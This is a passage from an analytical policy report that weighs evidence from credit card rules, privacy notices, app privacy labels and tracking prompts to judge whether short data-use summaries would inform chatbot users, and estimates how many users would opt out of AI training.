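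The fee limits saved borrowers an estimated $11.9 billion a year. Fees fell by 1.6% of the average amount owed, and by 5.3% for people with credit scores below 660, who had been paying much more in fees. The repayment disclosure raised the share of accounts paying at about the rate that would clear the balance in 36 months by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. The disclosure saved borrowers at most $57 million a year, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved.

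Agarwal and colleagues chose assumptions that would make the disclosure look as effective as possible. They supposed that everyone who switched to the 36-month payment would otherwise have paid nothing that month, which gives a saving of $24 a year for each account that changed. Only 0.4% of accounts changed, and the average balance was $1,251, so the saving as a share of all card debt was:

0.004 × $24 / $1,251 ≈ 0.0076%

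Applied to $744 billion of US card debt, that comes to $57 million. The true figure could be much lower, because some people who switched to the suggested payment may previously have been paying more, and the data could not show how many.

The net savings to borrowers are uncertain because banks could have raised interest rates to recover the lost fees. Agarwal and colleagues' best estimate was that banks recovered about none of the money this way, but they could rule out only a recovery of more than 61%. Even if banks had recovered that much on every account, borrowers would still have saved about $4.6 billion a year. The researchers also found no reduction in credit limits, but their data ended in 2011, too early to detect slower changes such as new kinds of fee.

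The two-hundredfold difference between the effects of the fee limits and the repayment box can't fairly be generalized to all limits and disclosures. Many customers who banked online never saw the box, because banks often put it only in the PDF of the full statement. Banks also left out the 36-month figure when it was below the minimum payment, as often happened with small debts. The response was about twice as large among accounts with more than $1,000 outstanding. The fee limits succeeded in a market where borrowers had been overlooking the fees. If borrowers had weighed every fee when choosing a card, or if competition had already eliminated the profit, banks would have had to raise other charges.

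The drop in over-limit fees is the most useful detail for AI terms. It accounted for roughly three-fifths of the total reduction, and the fees fell to almost nothing as soon as the opt-in rule began. Most banks kept letting many customers exceed their limits but stopped charging for it. Congress had left the fee legal and changed the default, which is closer to the AI CONSENT Act's approach to training than to the TLDR Act's summary requirement.

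### Why some disclosures did more than others

The table sets out the main disclosures that researchers have tested on borrowers' behaviour.

| Disclosure | Cost shown as | When borrowers saw it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US payday envelope | Dollar fees over three months, beside a credit card's | With the cash, before any later loan | 11% fewer loans over four months |
| Mexican rate letter | The customer's own interest rate | After borrowing | None detected |
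| Mexican price table | Rates and fees of competing cards | After borrowing, once or monthly | None detected |
| Brazilian repayment offer | Interest rate | In the offer itself | Small |
| CARD Act repayment box | Dollar cost of the customer's own debt | On each monthly statement | 0.4 points more accounts at about the suggested payment |

No single feature explains the differences. The Mexican price table offered a comparison, the Brazilian offers reached people at the moment of decision, and the CARD Act box gave a concrete dollar cost, but none had much effect. The payday message combined all three features. The high cost of payday loans may also have helped, since a borrower who learns that he could pay $270 instead of $15 has more reason to change than one who learns that another card's interest rate is ten points lower.

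How easily borrowers can act on the information probably matters as well. A payday borrower could respond by taking a smaller loan next time, or none. A Mexican cardholder who wanted a better rate had to find another bank, apply, and be accepted despite a risky credit record. Seira and colleagues wanted to test a message telling each customer how many pesos a year he would save at the cheapest bank, but could not. They suggest that making it easier to switch banks may be an important complement to disclosure.

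A data-use summary cannot give a dollar cost, but it could name a concrete consequence, such as a contractor reading the hospital letter. It could also appear when the user is about to upload the letter, because chatbot users, like payday borrowers, make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Users could easily act on the summary if the opt-out switch were on the same screen, but it would be much harder if they could refuse only by leaving the service.

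## Do people read and understand data-use terms when they are short and prominent?

Almost nobody opens terms that are behind a link, and a more visible link changes little. People who are asked to look at terms in a short, standard format understand them much better than a full policy. It is less clear what happens when nobody asks them to look, as is usual when people sign up for a chatbot.

### How many people open the terms

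Browsing records are better evidence of reading than surveys, because people may overstate in surveys how much they read. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. The records would miss anyone who read the licence while installing the program, but that group would have to be very large to change the conclusion that few shoppers read it.

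In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2011) used records from 47,399 households to compare contract readership at 81 software retailers, some of which made their contracts much easier to reach than others. More prominent contracts did not attract significantly more readers. The retailers had chosen their own designs, so this was not a randomised test. The contracts were also full-length, and a shopper who ignores a prominent link to several pages of legal text might still read six lines on the sign-up screen.

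Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick sign-up option. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that should have taken about half an hour to read. NameDrop's terms allowed it to pass users' data to their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. When the researchers asked about concerns with the policies, 98% of the students mentioned neither the data sharing nor the first-born clause.

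Chatbot users report reading more. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly, and 23.7% said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms. Some of them probably only glanced at it or gave the answer they thought was correct, as Durkin suspected of credit card holders.

### What reading would cost

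McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, produced the best-known estimate of the time that reading would take. They measured the policies of 75 popular websites, which ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, according to Out-Law News' *Average privacy policy takes 10 minutes to read, research finds*. The average was about 2,500 words, or 10 minutes at 250 words a minute. They also estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different websites a year:

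1,462 × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

That is about 30 eight-hour days. Senator Luján's office cites a figure of 76 working days in support of the TLDR Act. That figure appears to come from a 2012 magazine article about the same study, but the study's own figures do not support it.

The calculation is different for chatbots because most people use only a few. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of nine AI companies' privacy policies, up to August 2025. The table shows estimated reading times for five of these companies' policies, based on McDonald and Cranor's reading speed.

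| Company | Average length of policy (words) | Reading time (minutes) | Versions collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,797 | 11.2 | 22 since February 2021 |
| Anthropic | 3,768 | 15.1 | 13 since February 2023 |
| xAI | 5,646 | 22.6 | 9 since November 2023 |
| DeepSeek | 3,625 | 14.5 | 7 since November 2023 |
| Mistral | 2,462 | 9.8 | 12 since September 2023 |

Reading all five to choose between them would take about 73 minutes, not counting supplementary documents such as Anthropic's 24 relevant help articles. OpenAI revised its policy about every two and a half months, so keeping up by reading each new version in full would have taken nearly an hour a year.

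These are averages over several years. *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (Cawley, September 2026) gives a higher figure. At 250 words a minute, 20 minutes is 5,000 words, and only xAI's average in the table is longer than that. Current policies may be longer than the averages, or the newer estimate may assume slower reading or include more documents.

Whether AI policies are unusually long depends on the comparison. Tao and colleagues found them about 54% longer than a baseline of traditional software policies, but in *Privacy policy comparison reveals half have poor readability*, the Australian consumer group CHOICE reports an average of around 4,000 words for 75 policies that people often come across, including those of shops and banking apps.

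They are also hard to read. Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026) estimates that the policies of all 13 AI services it reviewed require a college graduate's reading level. The average American adult reads at about the level of a 12-year-old, according to *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025).

Still, a quarter of an hour is not long for a product that someone may use every day for years, so reading time can't be the only reason people skip the terms. They may also expect to gain little from reading, because they can't negotiate the terms and would probably accept them anyway. A 200-word data-use summary would take less than a minute to read and would cut the time needed to compare five chatbots from 73 minutes to about four. But it would give people a reason to read only if it also showed them something they could change.

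### Short formats in comprehension tests

The privacy "nutrition label" is an early version of the data-use summary. Kelley and colleagues (2009), in *A "Nutrition Label" for Privacy*, designed a table with a row for each type of information and columns for what a company does with it. Colours and symbols in the cells showed whether the company used the information that way, and whether by default or only after the person opted in. In a 24-person laboratory test, participants found answers faster and more accurately with the label than with an ordinary policy.

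*Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), a larger online study by the same team, tested five formats with 764 people. Three were standardised: the full table, a shorter table and a short text version. The other two were full policies and "layered" notices, which put a summary above a link to the full policy. People who saw any of the standardised formats found information more accurately and quickly. The layered notices did about as badly as the full policies, which is a poor sign for European regulators' recommendation to use them. The good result for standardised text suggests that consistent wording and order matter at least as much as the table layout.

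Elshout and colleagues tested shorter contracts in simulated online shops for the European Commission (*Study on Consumers' Attitudes towards Terms and Conditions*, 2016). When the terms were shorter and simpler, more people read them and people trusted them more, but understanding improved only slightly. Roughly one person in ten opened the terms when they were behind a link, while most people at least scanned them when they appeared on the screen automatically.

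Good design can make people trust a website more than they should. Waldman (2018), in *Privacy, Notice, and Design*, reviewed the privacy policies of 191 popular websites and surveyed 564 internet users about different designs. A policy's design significantly affected whether people would trust a website or do business with it, perhaps more than its content did, and attractive designs won trust even for highly invasive practices. A company free to design its own data-use summary could therefore reassure people without informing them, which is a good reason to prescribe the format and test it on people before making it law.

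### The bank privacy form

US regulators have already developed a simpler data-use notice for banks. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial companies to tell customers how they share personal information. Most customers received their first notices in 2001, and many of these were long and nearly unreadable. Regulators began to develop a better notice in 2004, and in 2006 Congress told them to produce a model form that was succinct, easy to understand and useful for comparing companies.

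The regulators hired the Kleimann Communication Group, a design and research firm, which interviewed consumers about successive drafts. Many consumers did not know that banks shared their information at all, so a bare list of practices meant little to them. They also found it hard to see which kinds of sharing they could stop. The firm added a short explanation of why the customer was receiving the notice and put the main facts in a table.

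Eight federal agencies adopted the final form in December 2009. The two-page form is headed "What does [bank] do with your personal information?" A table on the first page lists seven reasons for sharing, such as marketing by other companies. Beside each one, the bank states whether it shares information for that reason and whether the customer can limit it. The first page also explains how to limit sharing. The form is optional, but it protects banks that use it correctly, as Regulation Z's model forms protect lenders.

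Levy and Hastak (2008), in *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices*, tested a late draft of a table-format privacy notice on about a thousand people in shopping centres. They compared the table with a prose version, a notice built from the regulators' older sample clauses, and a notice like those banks were then using. The table did best overall, including at helping people compare how much information different banks shared.

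This is the closest precedent for AI because it concerns data and, like AI terms, has no single figure comparable to the APR. An AI version could have one row for training on chats and another for human review, with columns showing whether the company does each and whether the user can refuse.

The precedent also has two weaknesses. First, some of the rows are vague. Every bank shares data for "everyday business purposes", so a customer learns little from a "yes" beside that phrase. A chatbot company would probably want a similarly vague row, such as "improving our services". Second, the test of this form, like the mortgage-form tests, could not show how many customers would read it unprompted.

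The standard layout did help people who were willing to study many forms at once. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices*, Cranor and colleagues (2016) used a computer program to collect and compare the forms of 6,191 institutions. They found large differences in how much customer information the institutions shared, and few customers could have discovered these alone.

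### When nobody asks people to look

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, report the strongest evidence against short privacy notices. In an online survey, they showed Americans a privacy notice and then asked them about their sexual behaviour. The notice described invasive uses of the answers, which gave respondents good reason to be careful.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton showed respondents the same practices in different formats. Some saw a conventional long notice, others saw versions rewritten and laid out according to the usual advice on clear disclosure, and another group saw a warning label, a short box that prominently stated the most worrying practices. The researchers then measured how well respondents understood the practices, how much intimate information they disclosed and what rights they expected to have.

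The simpler formats had little or no effect on any of these. Respondents who saw the warning label did not understand the practices much better than those who saw the long notice, and they were about as willing to answer the questions.

People learned little from the warning, so the experiment cannot show how informed people would behave. The simplest explanation is that most of them clicked past the warning without taking it in. If they had understood it and answered anyway, that would suggest they didn't mind the practices.

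That would also explain the conflict with the label studies. Kelley's participants had to answer questions about a notice in front of them, so reading it was part of the task. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had come to complete a survey, and the notice only delayed them. They weren't told to study it and gained nothing by doing so. They may also have trusted the researchers whatever the notice said. Both results can be right, because the label studies tested whether a format can inform people who read it, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested whether it would get people to read.

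Signing up for a chatbot is more like taking Ben-Shahar and Chilton's survey than taking a comprehension test. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain a hospital letter has a reason to get past the sign-up screen quickly, so comprehension tests probably overstate what they would learn from a summary there.

A notice may attract more attention if it appears when someone is about to share something sensitive. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested this with ten computer science students and a simulated ChatGPT. The students were not told that the study was about privacy, and worked through tasks such as searching a housing contract that contained names and social security numbers.

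In the first session, the chatbot had no special notice. Eight students showed no concern for the sensitive details, and none looked for the privacy settings. In the second session, a panel appeared beside the chat whenever a student tried to send certain personal details. It highlighted them, offered to disguise them and gave shortcuts to the settings for training and memory. Eight students noticed or explored those settings, and five used at least one.

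The experiment was small, and everyone saw the panel in the second session, so practice could explain part of the change. Even so, an increase from none to eight is large for students who had used ChatGPT for at least a year.

The students' reactions also show how such a notice can fail. Several saw sensitive details that the panel had not flagged, such as a bank account number, but did not try to remove them. One student planned to opt out of training but decided to leave it on after reading ChatGPT's own description of the setting. The wording of the setting may therefore matter as much as how easy the setting is to find.

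Chen et al. (2024) tested a similar tool, CLEAR, which detects sensitive information as people write and summarises the relevant parts of the privacy policy. They found that it improved users' understanding of data practices and risks.

### What chatbot users already believe

A summary is most useful when people are uninformed or wrong. Malki and colleagues recruited their 211 participants without mentioning privacy, which reduced the risk of attracting people who already cared about it. More than 70% had a university degree, so the wider public may know less.

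Three-quarters of respondents had heard that companies might train on chats, but only 39.8% had heard that a company's staff might read them, and only 28.9% knew that they could opt out of training. Most (73.9%) were slightly concerned or not concerned at all about training itself. A summary that disclosed only training would therefore tell many users something they already knew and did not much mind. More of them would learn something new from a summary that also disclosed human review and the option to opt out of training.

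Many participants also misunderstood the opt-out. Malki and colleagues showed them a mock settings screen and asked what would happen if they switched training off. Slightly over half correctly answered that the model would keep what it had already learned from their chats, but 36% thought the company would remove it, and 10% thought the switch would do nothing. Almost half expected that deleting their chats would remove what the model had learned from them, immediately or within days. A summary could correct this in one sentence, such as "Opting out affects only future training."

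People in other studies were more suspicious. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) describes interviews with US women who had used AI for sexual and reproductive health questions. In those interviews, 15 participants believed that a company would probably keep copies of data they had deleted, whereas nearly everyone in the UK survey expected permanent deletion within a few days. The subject of the chats may explain some of this difference, because American women have had particular reason to worry about records of their reproductive health since 2022.

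Many people confide in chatbots even though they doubt their chats will stay private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 82% of surveyed ChatGPT users regarded chat data as sensitive. On average they disagreed that their chats would stay private, yet many had discussed their health or finances with ChatGPT. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports that a third of users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, though DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in the result. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 13 of 21 people interviewed about using chatbots for mental health said the companies were not open enough about how they handled data.

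Knowing more does not necessarily make people more careful. *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 people, mostly students and university staff. The researchers judged that 27% did not understand how chatbot companies handle data and 76% did not understand basic privacy risks. But some of the more expert participants were among the least protective of their information. They may have been less careful because they trusted the researchers' promise to anonymise everything and keep it away from outside AI companies.

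Better presentation would solve only part of the problem. In *What Users Ask, Policies Miss*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted 4,994 privacy concerns from Reddit discussions of five chatbots, compared them with the companies' policies, and identified 3,137 gaps. They attributed 40.7% of the gaps to users' lack of awareness, which a short summary might reduce. In another 36.6%, the policy did not address the AI feature that worried the user, so the company would have to disclose something new rather than redesign the existing text. These proportions are approximate, because people who post about privacy on Reddit are not typical users and the researchers relied partly on AI to classify the posts.

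### The general case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that disclosure laws rarely work in any field, from medical consent to mortgages. For a disclosure to help, lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must present them properly, and people must notice, read, understand and use them. A failure at any step can make the disclosure useless.

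They think most people would rather not make many of these decisions, and that adding information makes this worse in two ways. One disclosure can contain too much to absorb, and a person meets too many disclosures to attend to each. Lawmakers rarely consider the total number of disclosures, because each new rule seems like a small, reasonable burden by itself. The TLDR Act has this problem because it is not limited to chatbots, so a user who reads the first summary might ignore later ones.

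Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that simplification can solve the problem, because shortening the description of complicated facts does not make the facts simple. "You can opt out of training" is short, but at some companies the opt-out does not cover flagged chats or chats that the user has rated. Adding those exceptions makes the summary more accurate but harder to read.

Disclosure can also do harm, in their view, by giving lawmakers a way to look active while avoiding stronger rules, and by giving companies a defence when customers complain. The popularity of disclosure is weak evidence in its favour. *Are Privacy Policies Informational or Ideological?* (Bambauer, 2017) reports an experiment in which privacy notices neither alarmed consumers nor showed the signs of a useful notice. Participants still wanted companies to disclose their privacy practices, as they did for every other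 product feature tested, including mercury in vaccines.

Bubb (2015) argues in *TMI? Why the Optimal Architecture of Disclosure Remains TBD*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, that they condemn too broad a category. Many of their examples are long documents that nobody tested on ordinary readers, and the failure of a 30-page contract is little evidence that a one-page table would fail. The bank form and the mortgage prototype that Lacko and Pappalardo tested both performed better than the documents they might replace. The payday envelope reduced borrowing, even though its readers had not asked for the information.

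Ben-Shahar and Chilton's warning label is the strongest evidence against that reply, because it was short and prominent and still failed. But people saw it only once, on a single screen, on the way to something else. It had no switch beside it and did not reappear when they gave a particularly revealing answer. The experiment gives strong reason to doubt a one-time notice at sign-up, but less reason to doubt a notice that appears with a working opt-out when someone is about to upload a hospital letter. Evidence for that second design is thin, since the closest test had ten participants.

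## Does prominent disclosure change what people choose?

Prominent privacy information can change what people buy or download, especially when a better option is one click away. But the buttons, their wording and the default can also have a large effect on people's choices, even when the facts stay the same.

### Privacy ratings in search results

A shopping experiment in Pittsburgh produced one of the most favourable results for disclosure. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007) asked people to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy, each costing about $15, from real online shops with their own credit cards. Participants received $45 and kept whatever they didn't spend, so choosing a more expensive shop cost them money.

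They used a shopping search engine that could show a shop's privacy rating as a row of up to four green boxes. The cheapest shop came first and had no rating. Each of the next few cost roughly 25 cents more than the one before and had a better rating. One group saw these privacy ratings. A second saw the same boxes but believed they measured how accessible a site was to people with poor sight, and a third saw no boxes.

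Most people who saw no privacy ratings bought from the cheapest shop. INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), a press release on the published version of the study, reports that 47.4% of battery purchases in the privacy group went to the "high privacy" shop, against 5.6% in the group without boxes. For the sex toy, the figures were 33.3% and zero. People who saw the privacy ratings paid an average of 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the toy, about 4% each. The accessibility boxes made no significant difference, so the green boxes alone did not attract buyers.

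Only 48 participants completed the experiment, and Tsai and colleagues had screened out the people who worried least about privacy. They also explained the boxes before anyone started shopping. The shops were unfamiliar and all sold the same batteries, so participants gave up only a few cents by choosing the more private one. A user who switches chatbots usually gives up more than that.

The search engine's software compared each shop's policy with a preset list of privacy preferences and gave fewer boxes to shops whose policies conflicted with those preferences. It would be hard to give AI terms a single score like this because users differ over which practices matter most.

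### Demand after Apple's privacy labels

Apple introduced a standardised disclosure without a score. Since 14 December 2020, developers have had to fill in a privacy label when they submit a new or updated app to its App Store. The label lists the types of data the app collects and separates data used to track people across other companies' apps and websites from data linked to their identity and data not linked to it. It appears on the app's download page, below the ratings and reviews, and nobody has to look at it before downloading. (Developers fill in the labels themselves, and their accuracy is a separate problem.)

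Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared weekly downloads of the iPhone and Android versions of 7,692 popular US apps from January 2020 to August 2021. The Android versions had no such label at the time. For each app, they estimated the label's effect by subtracting the change in Android downloads from the change in iPhone downloads after the label appeared. This removes anything that affected both versions equally, such as a pandemic lockdown or an advertising campaign for the app.

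iPhone downloads fell by 11.7% relative to Android. When the researchers left out apps that never published a label, the fall was about 14%, and revenue from subscriptions and purchases inside the app fell by 15%. The fall in downloads was concentrated among apps that collected data for tracking, while other apps saw no significant change. This is the pattern to expect if people read the labels and avoided the more intrusive apps.

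The fall was 5.9 percentage points smaller for apps in the top tenth of their category by market share than for the rest. Bian and colleagues attribute this to a lack of good substitutes, since a person can easily find another flashlight app but not another network with all their friends on it. The big chatbots are probably somewhere in between, because they have close competitors but also hold users' past conversations.

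A 14% fall is surprisingly large for a box that many people would have to scroll down to see. The economist Ginger Jin gives reasons for caution in a set of discussion slides (Jin (2023), in *The Supply and Demand For Data Privacy*). Developers could choose when to update their apps, and so when to publish a label, and those who waited may have differed from those who did not. More importantly, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission for tracking in April 2021, within the study period. This change affected only iPhones and made it harder for developers to tell which advertisements led to downloads. Developers who then advertised less to iPhone users would have lost downloads even if nobody had read the labels, and the apps that tracked people most would presumably have lost the most downloads.

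The tracking prompt cannot explain the whole drop in the iPhone share of downloads. Many apps published their labels in December 2020 or January 2021, months before the prompt, and the share fell as soon as the labels appeared. But the measured effect kept growing over the following weeks, and the prompt may have caused some of that growth, so the 14% estimate is probably too high for the labels alone.

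Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found a much smaller effect using App Store rankings. They followed the top 100 apps in each of 22 categories from November 2020 to June 2021. Among top free apps, disclosing data in any one of the label's three sections was associated with a drop in rank of about 0.5%. An app in 50th place that disclosed data in all three would have dropped by less than one place. They found no significant effect for paid apps.

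The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rankings are relative, so if every app in a category lost 10% of its downloads, the rankings would not change. Garg and Telang also had no Android comparison and looked only at highly ranked apps, for which Bian and colleagues found smaller losses. Together the studies suggest that passive labels somewhat reduced demand for intrusive apps with good substitutes and had less effect on the apps most people use.

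### When people have to answer

Unlike Apple's privacy labels, the tracking prompt it introduced on 26 April 2021 requires users to make a choice before they can continue. An app must show a box with two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", before it can track someone across other companies' apps and websites. Previously, apps could track an iPhone user unless the user found and changed a setting on the phone.

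Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, analysed records of billions of advertisements and found that the share of US advertising traffic on Apple devices that companies could track fell from 73% to 18%. Besides traffic from people who refused tracking, the untrackable share includes traffic from children, people who had blocked all such requests, and apps that never asked, so the 18% is not a consent rate.

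Companies that sell advertising measurement publish acceptance rates for people who see the prompt. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* reports that acceptance was 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, based on data from one such company, Adjust. Adjust reports a rise to 38% by early 2026. Advanced Television's *Data* (2025) reports a rate of 50% from a competitor, AppsFlyer. The two firms have different customers and may count differently. By either firm's figures, at least half of the people asked in recent years have refused.

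Apple's prompt gave people information they might not have had, changed the default from tracking to no tracking, and made them answer. The fall from 73% to 18% does not show how much each change contributed, but other experiments have varied parts of the design separately.

Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, compared the tracking prompt with the one Apple uses for its own personalised ads, which describes their benefits, places the accept button prominently and avoids the word "tracking". The researchers randomly showed 11,000 iPhone users in the US and UK one prompt or the other, with the name of Apple or a familiar company such as Nike or Facebook on it. Of those shown the tracking prompt, 13% said they would accept, compared with 25% of those shown Apple's version. The difference was similar across third-party apps.

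The tracking prompt also increased, by 9.2 percentage points, the share of people who wrongly thought that accepting would let the app see their location. Some people may therefore have refused because of something the app was not asking for. These were survey answers about an imagined request, and two of the researchers worked for Meta, which has a financial interest in the subject. Still, the experiment shows that changing the wording and layout of a forced choice can produce very different results.

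Cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking, provide a second comparison. Kraft and colleagues summarise three field experiments by Utz and colleagues (2019) on a German shopping site with 82,890 visitors. Between 4% and 42% of visitors responded to the banner, depending on its position and design. Among those who responded, 67% to 83% accepted. Even if the most noticeable design had also had the highest acceptance rate, only about 35% of all visitors (0.42 × 0.83) would have actively agreed. Most visitors would still have ignored the banner, so the default would have applied to them.

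The buttons on a banner also affect whether people accept. In a smaller experiment by Nouwens and colleagues (2020), 40 Americans responded to eight banner designs. They accepted 55% of the time overall, but 77% of the time when the banner had no button for refusing immediately. Removing that button makes refusing take longer but gives people no new information about cookies.

### What chatbot users do

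Few experiments have tested how chatbot users behave after learning about training, retention or human review. In the closest study, by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, five of ten students used a privacy setting after a panel appeared beside the chat. The panel combined a warning with shortcuts to the settings, so the study cannot separate their effects, and it had no comparison group.

Other recent experiments cover related subjects. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with an interviewing chatbot, and some could then edit the transcript, either alone or with help from an AI tool. The AI tool reduced the amount of identifying information people left in, but it was a control offered after the conversation, not a notice before it. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as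 a stranger who would not remember the user with one that presented itself as getting to know the user. It measured how people felt about disclosing information. The framing concerned the chatbot's apparent memory, not the company's retention period.

A notice before a chat can have some effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, a chatbot persuaded people less if they had first read that it was meant to persuade them. But people can use that warning during the conversation. A notice that a contractor might read the conversation next month is less immediately useful, at least to someone who wants help with a hospital letter now.

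The notice that Anthropic showed in 2025 could have provided much better evidence. On 28 August, the company announced that it would train on consumer chats unless users refused. Existing users saw a pop-up about updated terms, with a large "Accept" button and a much smaller switch for training, which was on by default. They could choose "Not now" until a deadline, which Anthropic first set for 28 September and then moved to 8 October. After that, they had to accept the terms to keep using Claude, but they could still switch training off.

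If users left the switch on, Anthropic could train on their new chats and any old ones they resumed. Leaving it on also triggered the five-year retention period, which Anthropic listed as a separate change.

This notice was far more prominent than a link to a privacy policy. It also required users to decide whether to accept the terms, but anyone who pressed the big button without reading agreed to training as well. Apple's prompt has no such shortcut, because both of its buttons are choices about tracking.

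Anthropic has not published how many people switched training off, and no other major chatbot company appears to have published a similar figure, so researchers have to estimate how many users refuse training.

### How many users would refuse?

To refuse because of a disclosure, a user has to notice it, understand it, object to the practice and then act. The share who refuse is the product of four smaller shares:

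refuse = notice × understand × object × act

Each share must be calculated out of the people who got through the previous step. The table compares a policy behind a link, a prominent summary with a switch beside it, and a forced choice between two equally prominent buttons. Values marked "assumed" are guesses, and the others come from experiments or surveys on related subjects.

| Step | Linked policy | Prominent summary with switch | Forced choice |
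|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.2% | 70% | 100% (assumed) |
| Understand | 17% | 42% | 42% (assumed) |
| Object | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Act | 25% (assumed) | 63% | 100% (assumed) |
| **Refuse** | **0.002%** | **4.8%** | **10.9%** |

Out of a million users, about 20 would refuse with the linked policy, 48,000 with the summary and 109,000 with the forced choice.

The 0.2% for noticing a linked policy is the upper end of the range Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen found in software shoppers' browsing records. The rate in the European Commission's simulated shops was about 10%, which would raise the final figure to 0.1%.

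For the summary, the 70% comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, in which 79.1% of people who saw a notice about the chatbot's intent before the chat remembered it afterwards. Some of them may have been guessing, since 29.5% of a comparison group remembered an AI label that they had never seen. If people who missed the notice guessed "yes" at the same rate, the share *n* who really noticed it satisfies

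0.791 = *n* + 0.295 × (1 − *n*)

which gives *n* ≈ 0.70. This is still generous, because people in a paid study probably pay more attention than people signing up for a chatbot. If only 20% noticed the summary, about 1.4% would refuse.

The values for understanding come from *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 293 parents reviewed the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six formats and then took a six-question quiz. Of the parents who saw plain text, 17.4% got at least five answers right. The highest share was 41.7%, among parents who saw the full policy followed by seven illustrated slides on the main points. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A single question about training should be easier to understand than a whole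 policy, so 42% may be too low an estimate for the forced choice.

The 26% is the share of UK chatbot users in the survey by Malki and colleagues who were more than slightly concerned about training. A summary that also disclosed human review or a five-year retention period might lead more people to object. The 63% for acting on the summary is the weakest measured value in the table, because it comes from only eight students in Hadi Nezhad's study who noticed or explored the settings, five of whom used one. If users had to find the switch in a menu and only a quarter of those who objected did so, the summary's refusal rate would fall to about 1.9%.

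These numbers come from different groups of people, so they give only a rough idea of scale. People who open privacy policies are probably more worried than average, so the linked policy may do somewhat better than the table suggests. But it would have to do about 2,000 times better to match the summary. With either design, more than 95% of users would keep the default.

The forced-choice figure looks much too low beside Apple's prompt, which at least half of users refuse. One possible explanation is that people dislike tracking by advertisers more than AI training on their data. Another is that the calculation counts only people who refuse because they understand and object, although people who don't understand can also refuse. If the 58% who did not understand the question chose at random, half of them would refuse, adding 29 percentage points and bringing total refusals to about 40%. A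 forced choice can therefore change what happens to people's data much more than it changes what they know, and the wording of the buttons may influence what uninformed people choose.

### Does doing nothing mean that people don't mind?

If about 95% of people leave training switched on after seeing a clear summary, a company could say that they have made their choice. Some evidence supports this. In three of the six formats that Ma and colleagues tested, parents could agree to the policy whatever their quiz score, and understanding the policy made essentially no difference to whether they agreed. Of the 110 parents who failed the quiz, 107 agreed, as did 31 of the 32 who passed.

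What people say about privacy can also be a poor guide to what they do. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, describes a study of users of the Chinese payment app Alipay. The researchers found no relationship between how strongly users said they valued privacy and how often they shared their data with other services on the app. Users who were more worried about privacy had higher demand for digital services. In Malki's survey, nearly three-quarters of chatbot users had little or no concern about their data being used for training.

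The usual reply is that people who do nothing may be resigned, thinking that the company will get their data anyway or that no acceptable alternative exists. Many ChatGPT users discuss their health with it despite doubting that their chats will stay private. Someone who distrusts the switch has little reason to look for it, and someone who dislikes training on chats gains little by changing services when the competitors have the same default. Tsai's shoppers, by contrast, could see a better shop a line or two further down, and many chose it. The parents in Ma's experiment could only accept or refuse the app's terms. The request was also hypothetical, and the app's policy may not have seemed alarming.

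The response to Apple's prompt is harder to reconcile with the claim that silence means consent. Under the old default, companies could track 73% of US advertising traffic on Apple devices. When apps asked people directly, most refused, at least in the first years. If everyone behind that traffic had been content with tracking, most should have agreed, so their earlier inaction was evidently weak evidence of what they wanted.

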